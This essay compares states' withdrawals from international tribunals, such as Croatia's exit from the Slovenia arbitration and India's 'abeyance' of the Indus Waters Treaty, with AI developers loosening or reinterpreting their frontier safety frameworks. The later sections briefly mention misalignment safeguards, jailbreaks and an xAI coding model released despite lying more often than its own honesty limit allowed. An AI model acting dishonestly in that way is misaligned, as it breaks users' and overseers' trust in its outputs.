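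Even so, the tribunal was right to ask whether the defect could be repaired. If any serious misconduct let a party leave, a state that expected to lose would have a reason to look for some. Croatia had learned from the same calls both that the process was corrupt and that it was probably losing, and an observer cannot tell which led its parliament to act. Leaving is easier to justify when the tribunal refuses to investigate or the people at fault stay in place, but here they were gone within a day. The outcome is harder to defend as a deterrent, because the only consequence for Slovenia was a finding that it had broken the agreement.

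The final award of 29 June 2017 gave Slovenia most of the bay and a right of passage through Croatian waters to the open sea. Croatia refused to recognise it. In 2018 Slovenia sued Croatia at the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that Croatia was also breaking EU law by ignoring the award. On 31 January 2020 the judges held that they had no jurisdiction, because the alleged breaches of EU law depended on a border dispute under international law. They urged both governments to settle the dispute. The award is still valid, but Slovenia has not found a court that will enforce it.

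### India puts a treaty "in abeyance"

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives India the main rights to three eastern rivers and Pakistan the main rights to three western ones. India may still build hydropower plants on the western rivers if their design limits how much water they hold back. The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) reports that 80% of Pakistani farms depend on this water.

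Under the treaty, a neutral expert, an engineer, can decide certain technical questions. A court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can decide any question about the treaty. On 19 August 2016 Pakistan asked for such a court to rule on two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. On 4 October India asked for a neutral expert to rule on largely the same points. The World Bank, which helps make the appointments, paused both requests, then granted both in 2022.

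India's objection dates from then. According to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*, India argues that the treaty does not permit parallel proceedings on the same issues and that the neutral expert was the proper route. India took part in the expert's proceedings but refused to choose its two arbitrators or appear before the court, which sat with five members instead of seven. In July 2023 its members unanimously held that the court was properly constituted.

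On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up support for cross-border terrorism. In an official letter of 24 April, India gave further reasons, including population change, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. Pakistan replied that "abeyance" was not a term of international law.

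The court asked both states what this meant for the case. Only Pakistan answered, so the five members reconstructed India's position from its public statements. On 27 June 2025 they unanimously held that India's decision did not affect the court's competence. The Court of Arbitration reasoned in three steps:

- The treaty itself says that the court "shall decide all questions relating to its competence". India agreed to this when it ratified the treaty, so neither state can settle the question alone.
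- The treaty has no provision for suspension. It continues until the two governments end it by another ratified treaty. Compulsory settlement of disputes would be worthless if either side could halt a case already under way.
- The pending-case rule is also part of customary international law. Pakistan had filed in 2016, so nothing India did alone in 2025 could remove jurisdiction, although both parties together can agree to suspend a case.

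The court therefore did not have to decide what "abeyance" meant or whether India had good grounds for it. It applied the same rule to the neutral expert, so India could not unilaterally stop the process it had requested.

The court based the third step on a 1972 ICJ judgment in a dispute between the same two states. After hijackers took an Indian airliner to Pakistan in 1971, India banned Pakistani aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the council of the UN's civil aviation agency. India argued that the council had no jurisdiction because the aviation treaties between the two states were no longer in operation. When the council disagreed, India appealed to the ICJ. Pakistan tried to block the appeal by arguing that if the treaties were suspended, India could not use their appeal clause either.

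The ICJ rejected both arguments, holding that a "merely unilateral suspension" could not disable a jurisdiction clause, since one purpose of such a clause may be to test whether the suspension is valid. Otherwise a state could announce that a treaty had ended and so prevent any court from checking whether it had. The rule allowed the court to hear India's appeal in 1972, though India lost on the substance.

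### From the June award to late 2026

India "categorically rejected" the June 2025 award and said it did not recognise the court, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case* (2025). The court continued without India.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | The court is competent, despite the appointment of a neutral expert |
| 27 June 2025 | "Abeyance" does not remove that competence |
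| August 2025 | General interpretation of the treaty's rules on hydropower plants |
| November 2025 | Response to Pakistan's request for clarification |
| 15 May 2026 | Rules on maximum pondage, the water a plant may store for its operation |
| 31 August 2026 | The treaty remains in force, and India must limit work at Ratle |

In March 2026 Pakistan asked the court to decide whether the treaty was still in force, a question the court had left open in June 2025 (The Hitavada, *India rejects IWT ‘award’ by ‘illegal’ Court of Arbitration*, 2026). A three-day hearing ended on 28 April (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing*, 2026).

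On 31 August, the court found that "abeyance" could only mean that India was claiming to have suspended or ended the treaty. It examined every possible ground for doing so, including those in India's public statements, and unanimously found that none was sufficient, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty* (2026). It also barred India from pouring concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels. The limit lasts until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which is due around 16 July 2027.

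The same day, India said that the court's pronouncements, "now or in the future", would have no effect on its projects. Pakistan sent the ruling to the UN Security Council. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reports that India's foreign ministry dismissed Pakistan's letter on 22 September. India's position had not changed by October.

### Can a tribunal judge its own authority?

India's complaint about parallel proceedings has some substance. The World Bank said in 2022 that running the two processes together posed "practical and legal challenges". Pakistan had asked for a neutral expert in 2015 before seeking a court instead. In Business Standard's *Indus Waters dispute tests State sovereignty against international law* (2026), Rishabh Gandhi, a lawyer and former judge, says the expert's finding that the questions fell within his competence gives India's argument some weight.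 Gandhi sees the treaty's express grant of power to the court as India's main difficulty, but adds that this power has limits.

The order of events favours Pakistan, which requested the court almost seven weeks before India requested the expert. If a later request could displace a court, the defendant in every such case would make one. The two bodies have also reduced the overlap between their work. The expert said in January 2025 that the court's questions were "at a higher level" than his own, and the court left the design of Ratle to him in its 2026 order. Contradictory decisions on the same dam are therefore less likely than India suggested, though still possible.

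Letting a tribunal rule on its own validity is circular. India says the court does not lawfully exist, and the court has ruled that it does. That ruling is unlikely to persuade a state that already rejects the judges' authority.

But if each state could decide for itself whether a tribunal had jurisdiction, Guatemala would have been free of Liechtenstein's claim as soon as it sent its letter. A tribunal that decides its own jurisdiction can also find that it has none, as the ICJ did with Spain's claim in the *Estai* case. And a state loses little by appearing only to object to jurisdiction. After its objection failed, Guatemala returned to court and won, whereas India left Pakistan's account of the treaty largely unanswered.

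The Indus and Croatian cases lacked a second body to check the tribunal. Investment awards can go to an annulment committee or a national court, and Singapore's judges found that the arbitrators in the Lesotho case had exceeded their authority. States can take a disputed award to the ICJ if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Guinea-Bissau did so against Senegal, and in 1991 the ICJ upheld the award. Pakistan and India cannot do this under their optional clause declarations, because India's excludes disputes with current and former Commonwealth members. They would need a special agreement to go to the ICJ, and India, which says there is no award to review, has shown no interest in one.

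## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Guatemala told the ICJ in 1952 that the court no longer had jurisdiction over it, and India told the Court of Arbitration much the same in 2025, but both tribunals kept their cases. The table compares these two attempts with twelve others, each dated by the year the state acted.

| State | What it tried to leave or narrow | Notice required | Timing | Who ruled | Did jurisdiction survive? | What followed |
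|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1952 | Optional clause declaration | None; fixed five-year term | After filing | ICJ | Yes | Returned to court and won |
| France, 1974 | Optional clause declaration and General Act | Not at issue | After filing | ICJ | Not decided | Ignored the interim order, later stopped atmospheric tests |
| Jamaica, 1974 | Arbitration clauses in contracts | No unilateral exit | Before filing | ICSID arbitrators | Yes | Stayed away; Kaiser settled and the levy remained |
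| United States, 1984 | Optional clause declaration | Six months | Three days before filing | ICJ | Yes | Left the case and never paid |
| Canada, 1994 | Optional clause declaration | None | Before filing | ICJ | No | Settled the fishing dispute by negotiation |
| Peru, 1999 | Acceptance of the Inter-American Court | None stated | After filing | Inter-American Court | Yes | Refused, then returned under a new government |
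| Australia, 2002 | Optional clause declaration and law of the sea courts | None | Before filing | Conciliation commission | Only for conciliation | Signed a boundary treaty |
| Zimbabwe, 2009 | SADC Tribunal | Used no exit clause | After judgment | Zimbabwe's High Court | Yes, until governments closed the tribunal | Did not comply |
| Colombia, 2012 | Pact of Bogotá | One year | Notice before filing, exit after | ICJ | Yes | Defended both cases and lost one |
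| Venezuela, 2012 | ICSID Convention | Six months | Notice before filing, exit after | ICSID tribunals | Tribunals disagreed | Venoklim, Blue Bank and the glass companies all lost |
| Croatia, 2015 | Arbitration agreement | None; alleged a breach | After filing | The arbitrators | Yes | Rejected the award |
| Rwanda, 2016 | Declaration allowing individuals to sue | None stated; court set one year | After filing | African Court | Yes | Took no further part |
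| Philippines, 2018 | Rome Statute | One year | During a preliminary examination | ICC | Yes | Handed Duterte over in 2025 |
| India, 2025 | Indus Waters Treaty | No unilateral exit | After filing | Court of Arbitration | Yes | Rejects the rulings |

### Which withdrawals worked

Seven of the fourteen states withdrew after their opponents had filed a case. The most consistent result in the table is that none of the seven persuaded a court that its withdrawal had ended the case, although the ICJ never decided the point in France's case.

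Only Canada and Australia clearly kept a dispute away from judges, and both acted before anyone had filed a case. The United States, Colombia and Jamaica did so too, but they failed. Acting early worked only for states that were still free to change their consent at once. Canada and Australia had kept that right, but the United States and Colombia had promised notice and Jamaica had signed contracts. Venezuela's result is less clear because tribunals disagreed about whether investors could still accept its offers to arbitrate during the six months' notice.

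A notice period helps an opponent only if the opponent files before it ends. Nicaragua and Venoklim both filed in the last days before a withdrawal took effect. The ICC Prosecutor let the Philippines' one-year notice period pass, and the case against Duterte could continue only because the judges counted her preliminary examination as a pending matter.

Where a text had no rule on leaving, judges supplied one, but the rules differed. The Inter-American Court did not let a state leave its jurisdiction while staying in the convention, the African Court required one year's notice, and the ICJ required reasonable notice without saying how long that was. A state that leaves the question open can expect judges to refuse an immediate exit, but it cannot predict how long it will remain bound. Judges have been much less willing to override an express right to leave at once, and the ICJ has repeatedly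 accepted such rights in optional clause declarations.

### Winning jurisdiction and getting compliance

A ruling that the tribunal has jurisdiction gives the applicant a hearing and often a judgment, but the United States, Zimbabwe, Croatia and India refused to obey the rulings against them. Peru cooperated after Fujimori fell, and the Philippines did so after Marcos's alliance with the Duterte family collapsed. A change of government can also end a claim, as when a new government in Nicaragua stopped seeking compensation from the United States.

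This record is worse than the ICJ's usual one. Vermeer and Akande report that the academic literature mostly finds substantial compliance with the court's judgments, even in cases that one state brought on its own. The difference is not surprising, because a government that has already accepted the political damage of trying to leave a court has less to lose by ignoring the judgment. The table is therefore a fair guide to what happens once a government has decided that obeying would be too damaging, but a poor one to how often states obey courts in general.

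Jurisdiction has some value even if the losing state does not comply. It keeps a claim open until politics change, and it brings publicity. The ICJ has also held since 2001 that its interim measures are legally binding.

France took these effects seriously. In 1974 Guy Ladreit de Lacharrière, legal adviser to its foreign ministry, explained why France had ended its declaration outright instead of adding more reservations. In Vermeer and Akande's account of the reasoning, a state that relies on a reservation will probably still have to argue about jurisdiction, and may face interim measures before the judges decide whether the reservation applies. If a state has no declaration and no relevant treaty, the case does not enter the Court's list.

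### How far to trust the pattern

Fourteen cases are too few for percentages to mean much, and they are far from a random sample. Most became well known because a government tried something dramatic and an opponent fought it.

The table omits withdrawals that governments considered but never made, and claims that states never filed. If a legal adviser tells a minister that it is too late to escape a case, and the minister drops the idea, there is no ruling to study. There is also no ruling if a state decides not to sue because its opponent could withdraw with immediate effect. The table may therefore understate both how much firm exit rules restrain governments and how much easy exits discourage claims.

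In every case in the table except Zimbabwe's, the judges also had an interest in the answer because they were ruling on their own authority. The Inter-American and African courts ruled more broadly than their pending cases required.

Institutional self-interest cannot explain all of these rulings. The ICJ declined to hear Spain's case, and the tribunal in the glass companies' case dismissed a claim it could have kept. Zimbabwe's own High Court, which had no stake in the SADC Tribunal's power, found that the tribunal had jurisdiction. The pending-case rule also has a justification regardless of who applies it, because without it any defendant could end a case by withdrawing. The rules that judges created to fill gaps deserve more suspicion than this one.

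### What larger studies of exit have found

Political scientists and lawyers have studied exit across far more cases, but they mostly count departures from treaties and organisations rather than courts. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counts 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member through withdrawal, which suggests that many of the exits came from the same few treaties.

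These figures include routine withdrawals. For example, some labour and shipping conventions require a state to leave the old version when it joins the new one. Helfer also left out threats, notices that states cancelled before they took effect, and treaties with no express exit clause. The count is therefore weak evidence about states in the position of Peru or Rwanda.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses mainly news reports to identify 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It estimates that governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw. About half of the states that leave eventually return, often after a change in domestic politics or in the organisation. The United States, for example, has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency,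 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Peru's return to the Inter-American Court and Ecuador's to ICSID were therefore not unusual.

The same study found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. That seems to conflict with what happened at the African Court, where governments left after rulings they disliked. But a state that withdraws its declaration to that court remains in the African Union, so a count of departures from organisations would probably miss it. A court can also have strong powers for years before it uses them against a particular government.

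Schmidt studied the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from one, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Schmidt attributes this to damaged relations with those members, since states react very differently to the same public withdrawal. If that is right, a state that abandons a promise to a single opponent may lose little cooperation from other states.

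Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, analysed a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Seventy per cent had a withdrawal clause, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily suspend particular duties without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. About half provided for settling disputes, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the introduction to the same research. Negotiators were thus more likely to include terms for leaving than terms for resolving disputes.

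The length of notice also depends on the problem the agreement addresses. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) compared 86 agreements and found that longer notice periods were more common where each member would gain by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs.

Treaties are more likely to start with a long waiting period, during which no member may leave, when the worry is that governments will later lose interest in keeping their promises. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) attributes this finding to Koremenos's later work.

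Under the Paris climate agreement, a country must wait three years before it can give a year's notice of withdrawal. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, and President Biden brought it back 107 days later. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, the waiting period had expired, so leaving took only a year.

The research on exit clauses shows what negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether those clauses kept any state from leaving. But it does suggest that governments take exit terms seriously enough to adapt them to the risks they foresee.

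### The trade-off between joining and binding

Helfer's 2005 article also describes the tradeoff negotiators face when they write an exit clause. If the clause makes leaving easy, more states will join the treaty, and they may promise more, because a bad bargain cannot trap them. Once the treaty is in force, though, the same clause lets a member leave as soon as compliance becomes burdensome. Knowing this, the other members have less reason to invest in complying themselves.

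A strict exit rule makes promises more reliable, but some states may refuse to join, or may agree only to weaker terms. Others may join and then break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome. Helfer points to organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. The Soviet Union and its allies still left the World Health Organization, and Indonesia left the United Nations, but they returned within a few years. Zimbabwe, Croatia and India also had no convenient exit, and each denied the tribunal's authority instead.

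Easy exit has brought the optional clause neither wide membership nor broad promises. Most declarations can end overnight, yet Penny calculates that fewer than 40% of UN members have one, and that 58 of the 74 declarations then in force contained at least one substantive reservation. Under the ICJ's predecessor, 42 of the 55 eligible states, or 76%, had accepted compulsory jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice. That comparison is rough because dozens of states have since become independent, and without easy exit, membership might be even smaller and the promises even narrower.

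Whether a state joins also depends on whether it expects to sue or be sued. Vermeer and Akande found that applicants won at least part of their case on the merits in 17 of 28 completed cases brought since 2000 under advance consent, compared with 8 of 32 in the nearly four decades before the Nicaragua case. Better odds for applicants give states that expect to sue a reason to accept the court, and states that expect to be sued a reason to stay out, whatever the exit terms.

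Strict exit terms can even attract members. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, using membership data mainly from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. They also preferred types of exit clause they had accepted before, which suggests that habit matters too.

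This result does not overturn the trade-off. Few of the agreements had long notice periods, and signing a treaty is only the first step towards being bound by it. Peacock and colleagues note that accepting 24 months' notice instead of 12 costs a state little. But longer notice might attract members to an environmental treaty because it also binds their neighbours. A government that cuts pollution wants to know that its neighbours cannot suddenly stop doing the same.

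Under the optional clause, each state writes its own exit terms, so a government that promises six months' notice gets no equal promise in return, as the United States complained in 1984. That helps explain why most recent declarations allow immediate termination. AI developers also write their safety policies separately, which gives them a similar reason to keep their commitments easy to leave.

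## How AI developers have changed their safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each released a model that critics think their own frameworks should have delayed. Each company decided for itself whether it had kept to its terms, a decision that judges made for states in most of the tribunal cases.

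### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, mainly addresses the risk that people with modest resources will get help making chemical or biological weapons. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

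The promise to pause always had an exception, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pause therefore depended partly on rivals' actions well before 2026, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers took the commitment as firm.

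The October 2024 version also relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just broken. The company had promised to test its models every three months and had finished one round three days late. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, along with a few others, and said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. The reason is plausible and the lapse was trivial, but Anthropic still changed a rule that already applied to it.

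### The week before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard in ASL-3. The standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all insiders working for a state, and also "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

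Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal a model.

This reasoning has gaps. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not guard against insiders may also be easier for outsiders to steal from. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered. Stolen weights could also reach people who want a weapon, even if the thief had other motives.

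The timing is harder to defend. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it had little need to change the standard that week. If it did not, the old policy would have required temporary protections or a delay. A late change does not prove bad faith, because a developer may not discover that a rule is badly written until it first has to apply it. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or avoided a breach.

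### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The main reason it gives for the changes is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry.

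In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three more reasons:

- It had found the danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
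- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the further reason that, under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to a passage quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

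The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the old exception would have covered much of that situation.

Williams and Freund offer the best answer to this objection. If Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They think it is better for the company to admit a limit than to leave in place a promise it will not honour. They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals lagged behind, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

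### What Anthropic added

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead despite the risks. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

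Anthropic also made two promises to delay that depend on its competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all rivals at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

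Spain's optional clause declaration similarly ties its notice period to other states' promises. But states can read one another's declarations, while Anthropic has to estimate what its rivals are doing in private. The promise about having a clear lead may seldom apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

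Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months early.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions and that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who dismissed a critic for doubting that the policy made these conditions clear. Hubinger called them "very clear" and pointed to the commitment in bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future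 decisions. Habryka thinks these assurances made it more socially acceptable to work at Anthropic.

Hubinger later argued that the policy set lines but did not rule out moving them. The text supports this, because every version allowed for revision. But someone who heard only senior staff's confident descriptions of the policy could reasonably have expected a firmer commitment. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and said that the new commitments still had some weight.

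Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should be held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the rule. The critics mainly object that if a company can benefit from a promise for more than two years and then say that circumstances have changed, people have less reason to trust its next one.

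### Publication on the day a change takes effect

Anthropic's board must still approve changes in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the publication rule is looser than in the version METR compared. Under section 4 of the policy, Anthropic must publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it no longer has to give advance notice. Some optional clause declarations similarly let a government make amendments that take effect as soon as it notifies the UN.

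Anthropic has used this procedure often. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months:

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Dropped the unilateral pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Stated that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it; clarified the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
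| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who must see the full Risk Report |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the trust a new power over reviews, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. Other changes loosened it. The policy originally required Anthropic to show the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 reduced that requirement to 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

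The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the revised research threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. A steady rate of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. That reading made the threshold harder to reach, but four months later Anthropic declared that it had reached it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's amended share prospectus of 10 November, which bases the finding on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has seen from current ones.

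This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because Anthropic made an uncomfortable finding about its own technology under a policy that no longer required an automatic pause in response. But the finding also has weaker consequences than it might once have had, since whether Anthropic now has to delay depends largely on its own assessment of its competitors.

### How OpenAI, Google and xAI read their own rules

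In April 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that critics saw this as the start of a race to the bottom. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These limits are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

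A more revealing dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. This account comes from Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. Critics argued that under the framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI mentioned activating safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

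OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only if a model could also act independently over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the text was clear. Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, its reading made the safeguard depend on an ability it had no robust way to measure.

Google's dispute was about whether a model was new. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied.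 The spokesperson later said Google had run further safety tests before launch.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. The inference is reasonable but unproven, and Google may well have done the tests, but users had no published results to check for those seven days.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had the clearest rule. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a coding model, since such models act with less supervision. xAI's exception might have been sensible if it had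 been in the framework from the start. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

### Four ways a promise gives way

| What happened to the rule | Company episode | Closest tribunal case |
|---|---|---|
| Changed before it applied | OpenAI added its clause on rivals in 2025, and Anthropic dropped the pause in 2026 | Canada excluded fishing disputes before it seized the *Estai* |
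| Changed before it applied | Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 | The United States changed its declaration three days before Nicaragua sued |
| Changed while it applied | Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline | Peru tried to remove cases that were already pending |
| Reinterpreted | OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the disputed safeguards | Colombia read the Pact of Bogotá as blocking new cases from the day of its notice |
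| Reinterpreted | Google treated the updated Deep Think as covered by earlier evaluations | The United States said its notice clause covered termination but not modification |
| Ignored | xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit | India said the court's rulings would have no effect on its dams |

The entry for Claude Opus 4 depends on when Anthropic concluded that the model needed ASL-3, a date it has not made public. If Anthropic had reached that conclusion by 14 May, it changed the rule while the rule applied, and Peru is the better match.

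Peru, Colombia and the United States each failed because judges rejected their arguments. OpenAI and Google made comparable arguments about their own rules but did not need anyone else to accept them. Changes were at least easier to follow when companies revised their rules openly than when they reinterpreted them. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy, but outsiders discovered OpenAI's reading of its framework by studying a long safety report.

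### How widespread the retreat is

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached. Reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but they still gave its framework the highest grade of the nine companies, a B-minus. Anthropic also ranked first overall, with a C-plus.

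Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the finding on pauses, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents show how they made their commitments depend on competitors.

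### Restraint that cost something

The index's evidence predates reports by OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 that they had slowed work on their most advanced models. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* that the rating requires stronger safeguards. It had been rewriting its framework in August, as Astra neared that level, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company trying to avoid its commitments could have disputed the rating, as OpenAI had disputed the consequences of GPT-5.3-Codex's rating.

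In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says it isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely in internal use, and protects against misuse after release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage. The pause is stronger evidence of restraint than the list of safeguards, though it rests on OpenAI's own account.

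OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

Anthropic has slowed down too, nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

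These decisions count against the prediction that companies would never accept a serious delay. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and this significantly hurt the company. Responding to the November essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company in the near term.

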